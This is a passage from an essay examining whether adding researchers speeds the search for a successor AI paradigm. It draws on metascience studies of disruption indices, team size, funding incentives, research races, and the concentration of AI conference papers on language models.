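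Hsu's exception helps less if a method's advantage appears only at large scale. An experiment of 10²⁴ operations would take one H100 more than thirty years at peak speed. Only well-funded organizations could check a claim about performance at that scale, and they might not publish the results. Everyone else would have to judge the method by its theory or by small experiments that miss its advantage. A system that learns continuously on the job could also be hard to judge if the usual benchmarks don't measure that ability. Ideas like these would need to gather support slowly, and ideas seem less able to succeed that way as fields grow.

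Citation records measure attention to ideas, so a discovery that nobody cites barely appears in them. A field that has run out of new ideas could produce the same records as a field that has plenty but ignores them. The difference matters for AI because, if the field is overlooking good alternatives, reading existing proposals more carefully would help more than adding researchers.

### The disruption index

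Chu and Evans also use a measure designed to distinguish papers that start new directions from papers that extend old ones. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced this disruption index in 2017. It depends on whether later papers cite a work instead of its references or along with them:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the work.

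Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its references or both. Five cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and a reference, and three cite only a reference. The score, which can run from −1 to 1, is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3, so the paper is mildly disruptive. If all seven papers that cite it had also cited a reference, the score would be −0.7, and the paper would count as consolidating, meaning it builds on earlier work without displacing it.

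By this measure, a smaller share of papers is disruptive in larger fields. The last column below shows each field's output multiplied by the share of its papers that score in the top 5% of the whole database.

| Papers per year | Share scoring above zero | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Number in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

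The counts look more hopeful than the percentages, since a field with a hundred times as many papers has nearly seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If papers stand for research effort, parallel returns (λ) are about 0.4, close to the estimate for Stockfish. But the last tenfold increase in field size raises the number of highly disruptive papers by only two thirds, which implies a λ of about 0.2 and fits Trammell's expectation that λ falls as a field grows. These comparisons are rough because larger fields are mostly older, which mixes the effect of rising difficulty with that of size. The top 5% also begins at a disruption score of only 0.0256, so it includes many papers that nobody would call a new paradigm.

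### The dispute over declining disruption

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations from the first five years after publication. The average fell in every broad field. In the physical sciences it dropped from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010, falling fastest in the early decades.

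The average disruptiveness of papers can fall because researchers publish fewer disruptive papers or because they publish more of other kinds. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. In one, which covers 41 million papers, the share with a positive disruptiveness score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Kortum tried to explain the same pattern in patents, with a growing workforce producing a steady amount of major work. The exceptions among the 105 studies include a rise in the disruptiveness of AI papers after 2014, although AI patents show a decline.

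Errors in the databases may account for part of the fall. If a database is missing the reference list of the paper in the example above, no later paper can count toward B or R. All seven papers that cite it then count toward F, and its score rises from 0.3 to 7/7, or 1, the maximum. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the 2023 study. The study's analysis included these papers, but a bug in the plotting software left them out of a chart of the scores.

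Holst and colleagues then examined SciSciNet, a free alternative to the Web of Science, where 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They drew 100 such papers at random and found references in 93 of the original documents. Records with missing references became rarer over the years, so the average score would have fallen even if science had not changed. When they removed all papers with a score of 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller.

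Nature published a version of this critique on August 12, 2026, with a reply. Its title now says that such errors "can partially drive" the measured decline, according to VUB, the critics' university in Brussels. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, says the 2023 study gives no reliable basis for claiming that science is becoming less groundbreaking, though he does not claim that it is becoming more so.

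Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of the reply, object to the critics' data from SciSciNet, where the share of papers without references is nearly three times that in their own source. They matched most of the critics' sample to another database and found that a fifth of it was not research. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references for a database to omit. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 are also in the Web of Science, which properly records the references for 45 of them.

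To address the criticism, they also repeated the analysis without any zero-reference papers, and average disruptiveness in SciSciNet still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' regression to their own data, the disruptiveness score fell by 0.082. That is nearly as large as the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

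Given the reply, it is hard to attribute the whole decline to missing references, but the index is still not robust. Papers with a score of 1 make up 4.3% of the Web of Science sample, so they add 0.043 to an average that Park and colleagues put at 0.040. Without these papers, the average would be roughly zero.

Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. Suppose the paper in the example also cites a famous work, and 90 other papers cite that work but not the paper. R rises from 3 to 93, and the score falls from 0.3 to 0.03, although nobody's opinion of the paper has changed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that the general growth in citations distorts the trend in this way. The Economist reports that after correcting for it, the paper found disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The Illusive Slump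 of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, particularly in information technology.

Studies that don't rely on citations also found less disruption over time. Wu, Wu and colleagues list some that compared the text of patents or the similarity of car models. A moderate decline in average disruption therefore seems more likely than none, though its size is uncertain. The figures for disruption in large and small fields use the same index and share its problems, but the figures for the concentration and stability of citations don't use it.

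### Small and large teams

The size of a field may matter less than how its members organize their work. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They begin with two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Most later papers that cite the first, a 1987 model of how avalanches arise, do not cite its references. Papers that cite the second, on the 1995 creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium gas, nearly always cite the earlier work too, although the achievement won a share of a Nobel Prize.

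As teams grow from one member to fifty, disruption falls steadily, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A single author is as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also draw on older and less popular work, and their own work takes longer to gain recognition.

Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same author, adjusting for subject matter, to check whether the effect arose because different kinds of people choose different teams. About two thirds of the effect remained. This is better evidence than a comparison between different authors, but it doesn't show that team size is the cause, because an author may pursue a bold idea alone and join a large team for a safer project. The result is weakest in the fields closest to AI, computer science and engineering, where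 the pattern did not hold consistently. Researchers in those fields publish much of their main work at conferences, and the data covered only journals.

Larger teams also cite more references, which can lower their disruption scores automatically. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until they had as few as single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher than smaller ones. Huang and Xie propose an alternative index that calculates the score for each reference separately and averages the results. In a test on computer science papers that later won awards for lasting influence, the original index ranked an award winner above an ordinary paper 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the alternative did so 94% of the time.

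Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the alternative index can hardly detect consolidating work. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the alternative. The paper on sodium gas goes from −0.55 to 0.61. Most references in a famous paper are much less famous than the paper itself, so few of the later papers that cite it can also cite any one of them. Averaging over all the references therefore raises the score. When Lin, Yang and Wu hold the number of references fixed in their own comparison, larger teams' papers are still more likely to be among the most consolidating 5%.

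That comparison leaves open whether small teams produce more of the most disruptive work, the kind that matters for a new paradigm. If they do, the number of small groups free to follow their own ideas would predict the next discovery in AI better than total headcount. More funding might not create such groups. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe ones because they expect this, or teams may feel bound to the plan they promised. Citation records can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing grants with different rules might.

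## Experiments on crowding, incentives and exploration

Two American funders of biomedical research give grants under very different rules. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, supports selected scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change research direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, usually pays for a defined project, reviews it sooner and is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

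*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the 1990s with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group's record would predict, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also moved into topics new to them. Their failures, defined as papers with fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work, rose by 35%.

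HHMI chooses people for their promise, and it may notice promise that publication records don't reveal. But if it had only picked more talented people, a smaller share of their papers should have failed. The share hardly changed, which fits the idea that they took more risks. The comparison can't separate the effect of freedom from that of secure money. These few dozen outstanding scientists may also have used their freedom better than the average recruit to AI would.

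The length of the review cycle probably matters in any field. A researcher who has to show results within two years has little reason to start a project that will look like a failure for its first four years.

### Why promising directions attract too many people

Scientific credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first, which also causes crowding, even when funders are patient. A team deciding whether to join a race considers its own chance of winning and ignores how much it lowers everyone else's. Hill and Stein (2025) mention this in *Race to the Bottom* as a reason too many researchers may enter promising areas.

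An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each team in a popular direction has a 10% chance of making a discovery worth 100 points of credit, and the successful teams are equally likely to be first. A team that instead works alone on an alternative has a 5% chance of an equally valuable discovery, so it can expect 5 points.

| Teams in the popular direction | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected credit per team | Expected value added by the last team |
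|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 52% | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 81% | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Teams keep joining until there are 16, because even the sixteenth expects slightly more credit than it would get by working alone on an alternative. But from the eighth team on, each adds less to the field than it would by working on an alternative. If nine of the 16 teams each worked on a different alternative, the expected number of discoveries would rise from 0.81 to 0.97.

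None of these teams imitates another. Crowding becomes herding when a direction attracts researchers because others are already working on it. A popular direction has more jobs and more reviewers who understand the work. When an unusual idea fails, people also tend to blame the researcher's judgement rather than bad luck, as they would for a popular one. Reviewers who judge new papers by their resemblance to famous ones, as Chu and Evans describe, add to this pressure. A researcher can therefore choose the popular direction for career reasons while believing that an alternative is more likely to succeed.

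The reward for coming second also matters. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured it in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive's time stamps show when two teams were working on the same protein without building on each other's results. Hill and Stein found that the second team's paper receives 21% fewer citations and is less likely to appear in a top journal. In an earlier version, Hill and Stein (2023) found that the second team was only 2.6% less likely to publish at all and concluded that these races are not winner-take-all.

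Giving substantial credit to teams that succeed too late makes science less harsh, but it also weakens the main deterrent to crowding. If every such team still gets 79 points in the example above, the expected credit in the popular direction never falls below 7.9 points, however many teams join, so nobody has a reason to work on an alternative. The real effect should be weaker, because citations are only a rough measure of credit and a tenth team would presumably get less than a second.

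### How races affect the quality of research

*Race to the Bottom* examines how competition affects the quality of research. The Protein Data Bank suits this question because it scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of the protein's importance. Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential from facts researchers knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

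The high-potential projects were four percentage points more likely to end in a race, an increase of 60%. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at federally funded scientists whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These scientists publish about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. In their work, quality fell less steeply as potential rose, which suggests that competition causes a good part of the decline.

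Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results and randomly varied its description. Those who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a competitor at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected a middling one. Respondents who were told that a competitor was very likely planned to spend 11 months finishing the project instead of 17, and to do slightly fewer checks. A wider survey, with 8,237 complete responses from structural biologists and researchers in nine other fields, gave broadly similar results, but a project's promise had less effect on expectations of competition outside structural biology.

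Computer science was not among the surveyed fields. Hill and Stein expect important projects to attract the most competition only where researchers agree on which projects are promising, and they think such agreement may be missing in the search for new lines of inquiry. In AI, researchers are more likely to agree on the promise of raising a score on a well-known benchmark than on where to look for a successor paradigm. Races should therefore draw people toward benchmark work, which would also suffer most from haste.

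Haste could still harm the search for a successor. A team in a hurry may reject a new architecture before finding good settings for it. In structural biology, other scientists eventually make up most of the quality lost to haste, but the first improved version takes 3.1 years on average to appear, and they usually have to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Mistakes in small AI experiments should matter less, because repeating one takes days. A failed large-scale test matters more, because few organizations can afford to repeat it.

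### What it costs to change direction

If too many people work in one direction, a funder could pay some of them to move. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much this would cost using NIH competitions that set aside money for a particular topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. He measured how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work and observed who applied. Their decisions showed whether the money was worth the trouble of changing topic.

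Most scientists prefer to stay close to what they know. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity between past work and a grant's topic has roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applies as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of funding on offer matters much less. *Scientist led or mission oriented* cites Myers (2019), who found that it takes about $4 million in expected funding to get a scientist to make a 30% change in what they study, far more than any common NIH grant provides.

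It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very similar next project, while a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one of average similarity. His estimates imply that the team would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial. Both projects are still vaccine research in monkeys, so moving from transformers to an untested architecture would presumably be a much larger change.

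Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more and moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. However, targeted competitions seem to attract more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than make up for the added cost.

Biologists may find it harder to change direction than AI researchers do. Their equipment is often specific to one kind of experiment, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000, whereas the same chips can train many kinds of network. AI researchers can also use their programming and statistics skills in a new direction. But an AI researcher who leaves a well-funded direction may lose access to most of those chips, a problem that Myers's biologists faced less.

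Cost alone is unlikely to stop the largest companies from redirecting researchers. At Myers's price, redirecting a thousand scientists by 30% would take about $4 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Even if redirecting AI researchers cost several times more, the largest companies could afford it.

Newcomers should be the easiest people to direct toward alternatives, since they have no past work to abandon. A growing field has more newcomers than a stable one, but whether they work on alternatives depends on who trains and hires them. A student who spends five years improving language models will find it as hard to switch as everyone else in the laboratory.

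### What changes when a leading scientist dies

Leading researchers can also influence what other people choose to work on. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined this influence through the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. These deaths give good evidence of cause because they usually have nothing to do with the state of the field, especially when they are sudden.

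The economists divided each scientist's recent work into narrow subfields, using the subject terms that librarians assign to biomedical papers. They matched these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. After a scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The outsiders' output kept growing and fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years.

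The newcomers' papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on other literature, and the increase came entirely from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

Total output increased by only about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance, so these subfields received important new work without getting noticeably larger. This may be the study's most relevant finding on whether more researchers bring the next paradigm sooner, because a change in who felt free to enter produced the kind of work that adding researchers is supposed to produce.

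The leading scientists rarely seem to have kept outsiders away on purpose. Fewer than 1% sat on the NIH panels that review grants, and few had much editorial power. Most of the outsiders who entered did so after the deaths of the most accomplished scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. Outsiders entered less often where the survivors formed a close network or controlled grants and journals.

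A subfield in this study contained about 76 papers on average, which is closer to one technique in AI than to a paradigm. Azoulay and colleagues also limit their claims to ordinary progress within an accepted framework. They note that earlier research gave little support to the belief that established scientists are slower than young ones to accept a new paradigm. They also warn against applying their results to fields with a few very large teams, such as particle physics. Academic AI research has many small groups, as biomedicine does, but the companies that train the largest models look more like particle physics.

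### When research money grows quickly

A sudden rise in funding can change pay and careers before it changes what researchers discover. Austan Goolsbee's 1998 paper *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* used American survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training more scientists takes years, so when the government spends more, employers bid up the pay of existing scientists and engineers. Pay rose most in fields that depended on defence spending, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

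Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. The same effect should be strong for experienced AI researchers, whom companies can't train quickly, but salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing a model. The rest goes mainly to compute, and chipmakers can increase supply faster than universities can train researchers.

Higher pay in the favored direction also makes researchers more expensive for everyone else. Goolsbee found that government money raised salaries even at firms that received none of it, which displaced some of their research. A boom in language models could likewise reduce the number of people looking for alternatives, even if the total number of AI researchers rises. A university group or small company with an unusual idea has to compete for the same people without the revenue that funds rival offers.

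Congress created a larger surge when it doubled the NIH budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then let growth nearly stop. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused serious adjustment problems, especially for younger researchers. Universities had expanded and trained more scientists, who then competed for money that was no longer growing. The success rate of grant applications fell from about 30% at the end of the doubling to about 20% three years later.

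The doubling had no control group, so we can't tell how many discoveries the extra money produced. But it does show that the years after a surge can be worse for unusual ideas than the surge itself. When reviewers reject four applications out of five, applicants have good reason to propose something safe. Young researchers, who have the least to lose by changing direction, are also the first to run out of money. AI depends more on private investors than on a legislature, but its funding can't keep growing at the present rate either, and the growth may slow just as abruptly.

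### Groups searching for the best solution

Unlike studies of real fields, simulations and laboratory experiments can show what researchers would have found if they had organized themselves differently, because the designers know the best solution from the start. Several have tested whether groups do better when everyone can see everyone else's results, and their findings conflict.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 problem solvers. Each solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several of the others. Such a problem has many local peaks, solutions that no single change can improve even though better ones exist. In each round, a solver copied a better solution if it could see one, and otherwise tried changing one of its own choices.

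When every solver could see all the others, the group improved quickly and then stopped, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution. When each solver could see only a few neighbors, good solutions spread slowly and the group did worse at first, but it kept a variety of solutions for longer and usually finished with a better one.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea with people in their 2012 paper *Collaborative Learning in Networks* and got the opposite result. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 players looked for oil on a map with one high peak and many lower ones. Each player could see the results of a few others, and the groups differed in how quickly information could spread through them. Groups in which information spread faster did better, even though the misleading lower peaks should have favored slower groups.

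The players and the problem both help explain the difference. Lazer and Friedman's solvers always copied a better solution when they saw one, while people sometimes kept exploring. The oil map also had only two dimensions, so a player could find the high peak by a lucky jump, and the others then gained from hearing about it quickly. Fast communication does little harm when someone keeps exploring and a single discovery is enough.

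Some problems require people to combine discoveries. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups to develop a virtual medicine from a set of ingredients. Players could improve it along separate lines, and the best medicines combined products from more than one line. In fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful player, so the group soon had only one line left. Partly connected groups kept several lines going, and some produced complex medicines that no fully connected group made.

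The leap in computer chess in 2020 came about in a similar way, when Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network from programmers of Japanese chess. If both communities had worked on the same program with the same tests, the network might have lost its early comparisons and been dropped. Working separately let them develop different methods, and they still had enough contact for someone to bring the idea from one community to the other.

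*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), by Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso and colleagues, describes another reason for groups to converge. In their online experiment, participants chose among projects of unknown value, and some groups received accurate data about one of them. Groups that received data about a project of middling value were less likely to find the best project than groups that received no data. The data made a decent option so attractive that too few people tried anything else.

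Suppose, for example, that five projects are worth 100, 60, 10, 10 and 10, and nobody knows which is which. If five people each choose one at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds the project worth 100. Then suppose everyone learns which project is worth 60. The other four are worth 32.5 on average, so a person with a single choice chooses the project worth 60, and nobody finds the best one.

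Staying with the 60 is better for up to three rounds, but with four or more, trying an unknown project first has the higher expected total, because a discovery can be used in every later round. HHMI gave its scientists this advantage of a longer horizon. In a group whose members share their results, however, each would prefer that somebody else explore, since everyone can copy a discovery.

Language models look like the project worth 60, or perhaps 90, in this example. Developers have excellent data on them, including scaling laws that predict how much better a larger model will be, and have no comparable information about any alternative. The comparison is discouraging only if some alternative is worth more, because the field loses nothing by converging on language models if they are the best option.

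### When more people widen the search

These studies changed funding rules, the leadership of a field, the information people had or the connections between them. None varied the number of researchers alone. Each change altered what people worked on, sometimes a great deal, while the number of people stayed the same or nearly so. This is indirect evidence about headcount, but it suggests that headcount has less influence than these other factors on whether a field explores alternatives.

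By default, a new researcher faces the same incentives as the last one and so makes the same choice, until the popular direction is so crowded that an alternative offers a higher expected reward. In the earlier example, the seventeenth team would expect only 4.9 points from joining the race and would do better alone. Every later team would also choose an alternative, so further growth would widen the search without any help from funders.

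That depends on the reward staying the same. If a discovery in the popular direction becomes worth 200 points while the alternatives are worth no more than before, the popular direction has room for 39 teams instead of 16. A field could then more than double in size without any team turning to the alternatives. In AI, the commercial value of language models has grown along with the workforce, so the number of researchers needed before newcomers turn to alternatives may keep rising.

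Growth should do more for exploration where newcomers can choose a direction before they specialize, and where someone will support them through several years without results. They also need enough compute to test an idea fairly, and enough distance from the main effort that they don't abandon the idea at the first unfavorable comparison. The distance matters most if the next paradigm has to combine separate lines of work. If it is a single method whose advantage is clear as soon as someone tries it, Mason and Watts's result applies, and a large, closely connected field should adopt it very quickly once a few people have searched for it.

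## Where AI researchers and money go now

New researchers widen the search for the next paradigm only if some of them work on alternatives to the current one. The best public record of what researchers work on is the papers that the main AI conferences accept. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted the topics of 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025 at ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers.

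The keyword method misses many papers. It finds none on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, before 2023, although NeurIPS published a well-known one in 2018. Other counts are higher. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) already found a share of about 20% at the three general conferences in 2024. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found signs of language models or other foundation models (large models trained on broad data) in 2,260 of 5,410 posters, though that count may include papers that only use a language model as a tool. The share is larger at conferences on language. *LLLMs* (2025), which used a language model to classify the papers, puts it at 75% for ACL.

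| Papers | Date | Share on language models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conferences | 2022 | under 4% | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| Five conferences | 2023 | 8% | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| Five conferences | 2025 | 19% | Khanbayov and Kurban |
| NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML | 2024 | about 20% | *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* |
| ICLR posters | 2026 | 42% | PIRA Blog |
| ACL | late 2024 | 75% | *LLLMs* |

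Some of the rise at the general conferences comes from researchers who changed where they publish without changing their subject. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks language-processing researchers, who by 2025 were publishing 31% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences, up from about 4%.

None of these studies counts the papers that try to replace the language model. PIRA Blog found that 47% of the language-model posters at ICLR dealt with efficiency, 44% with evaluation and 42% with reasoning (a poster can fall into several groups). All of this is work on the existing paradigm. Most of the 58% of posters that were not about language models don't propose a replacement either, since they cover image generation, privacy, theory and many other subjects. The share of papers on language models therefore shows how common that subject is, and sets only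 a loose upper limit on how many papers look for alternatives.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) measured the variety of topics in AI research before ChatGPT. It took the 1.84 million articles on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and selected those that used AI vocabulary. It then sorted these into several hundred topics using a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts.

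They used three kinds of diversity measure. The simplest, balance, depends only on how evenly papers are spread over topics. The second, the Rao–Stirling index, also considers how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. The sum runs over all pairs of different topics, in both orders. A field with three topics at a distance of 1 from each other scores 0.67 if they have equal shares, but only 0.34 if one has 80% of the papers and the others 10% each. The third measure, Weitzman's, uses only the distances, so it would give the same score in both cases. A field can look diverse on that measure even if nearly everyone works on one topic, as long as a few people work on the others.

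Balance and the Rao–Stirling index, two measures of topic diversity, rose strongly after 2012 but stagnated from 2017, while the number of papers kept climbing. Klinger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the topic model, redefined which papers count as AI, or sampled the same number of papers from each year. In some of these checks, diversity fell slightly at the end of the period.

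The variety of topics could rise after 2012, even as deep learning took over the field, because the measures mix methods with applications. When researchers apply the same kind of network to X-rays, translation and traffic, the number of topics grows while the number of core methods may shrink. Klinger and colleagues found that topics tied to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, lost ground over the period. So the variety of approaches may have started to fall well before the variety of topics stopped rising.

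Papers with authors from companies were less diverse than the rest on every measure, even in random samples of equal size. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. In regressions on 188 of them, the estimated effect of being a company was within two standard errors of zero in 13 of 18 versions. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, but so were MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which suggests that academic freedom alone doesn't produce variety.

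*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that papers across computer science became steadily more alike in their use of terms from 2015 to 2025. The study compared the full texts of papers and measured the average distance between pairs on a scale from 0 (identical use of terms) to 1 (no overlap). The distance fell in almost a straight line in computer science, slightly more slowly since 2021, but stayed flat in physics and mathematics. The researchers attribute the fall to the field's convergence on deep learning and later on generative AI.

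This may overstate how much AI itself has narrowed. If AI papers make up a growing share of computer science, two computer science papers drawn at random will resemble each other more often, even if AI is as varied as before. Standardized formatting can also make papers look more alike. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about licensing, contributor roles and the like from biomedical papers, most of the apparent convergence disappeared. They report this correction only for the biomedical fields, although computer scientists have also adopted more uniform section headings. Still, the trend in computer science began seven years before ChatGPT, so language models continued a convergence that deep learning had begun.

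### What keeps the incumbent in place

AI researchers crowd into promising directions for the same reasons as researchers in other fields, and also because AI depends on particular chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ideas that lose for this reason look like failures, and progress can stall for years. Klinger and colleagues point out that the core ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s. Those ideas had to wait for graphics chips, which engineers had designed for video games.

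The lottery can lead laboratories to reject a good idea. Suppose a new architecture needs half as many operations as the transformer but runs at 10% of a chip's peak speed, while the transformer runs at 50%. The new architecture would take two and a half times as long to train as the transformer, and most laboratories would drop it. On a chip that suited both equally well, it would take half as long as the transformer. Hooker warns that this disadvantage grows as chipmakers specialise their products for the methods already in use.

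*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the same danger for text diffusion models, which begin with a rough version of a whole passage and refine it over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. If engineers optimise hardware only for transformers, text diffusion might lose out even if it would have been better in the long run. The paper adds that hardware lotteries also help by concentrating effort on whatever researchers can make work now. Deep learning benefited in this way around 2012.

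Software has a similar effect. Every team that adopts the transformer adds code, trained people and data that make it cheaper for the next team to use. Klinger and colleagues warn that such effects can lock a field into a design regardless of its merits, and give the QWERTY keyboard as the classic example. They cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers keep improving the dominant technology even though society would gain from maintaining an alternative, because whoever maintains it pays the full cost and most of the benefit goes to those who need it later.

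Benchmarks also favour the current paradigm. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common keywords among the submissions. Five are spellings of "large language model", two are spellings of "reinforcement learning", and the other is "benchmark". PIRA Blog estimates that about one in twelve language-model posters mainly introduced a new benchmark. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulated world has no score on a test of written questions, however promising it is.

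Language models also bring in revenue now, while a company would have to fund an alternative for years before earning anything from it. As companies compete for that revenue, they publish less of their research. Outsiders then can't tell which alternatives a company has already tried, and may spend years repeating its failures. This secrecy also makes it hard to estimate how much the large companies explore alternatives, so conference papers may understate it.

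### Complaints from prominent researchers

Three researchers who helped shape the field have said that language models, or the race to scale them up, crowd out other ideas. In June 2024 François Chollet, then at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward general AI by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI's success had led laboratories to stop publishing their best research and had drawn nearly everyone into language models.

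Llion Jones, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, said at a TED AI conference in October 2025 that AI had never had so much money and talent, and that this had narrowed research because investors want returns and researchers fear that a rival will publish first. He recalled that before 2017 many people worked on small improvements to recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, and that the transformer made most of that work obsolete. He thought the same could be happening again.

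In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and OpenAI's former chief scientist, called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which everyone did the same thing because it reliably worked. He expected a return to research, this time with much larger computers. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that he still held this view the following summer.

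All three had a stake in the matter. Jones had co-founded a company that looks for other methods, and Sutskever was running one. Chollet was launching a prize for progress on a test he had published in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new skills. Language models scored poorly on the test at the time. Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is a guess, with no calculation behind it. Their factual claims, though, largely match the paper counts, and Jones and Sutskever had seen firsthand how the earlier breakthroughs came about.

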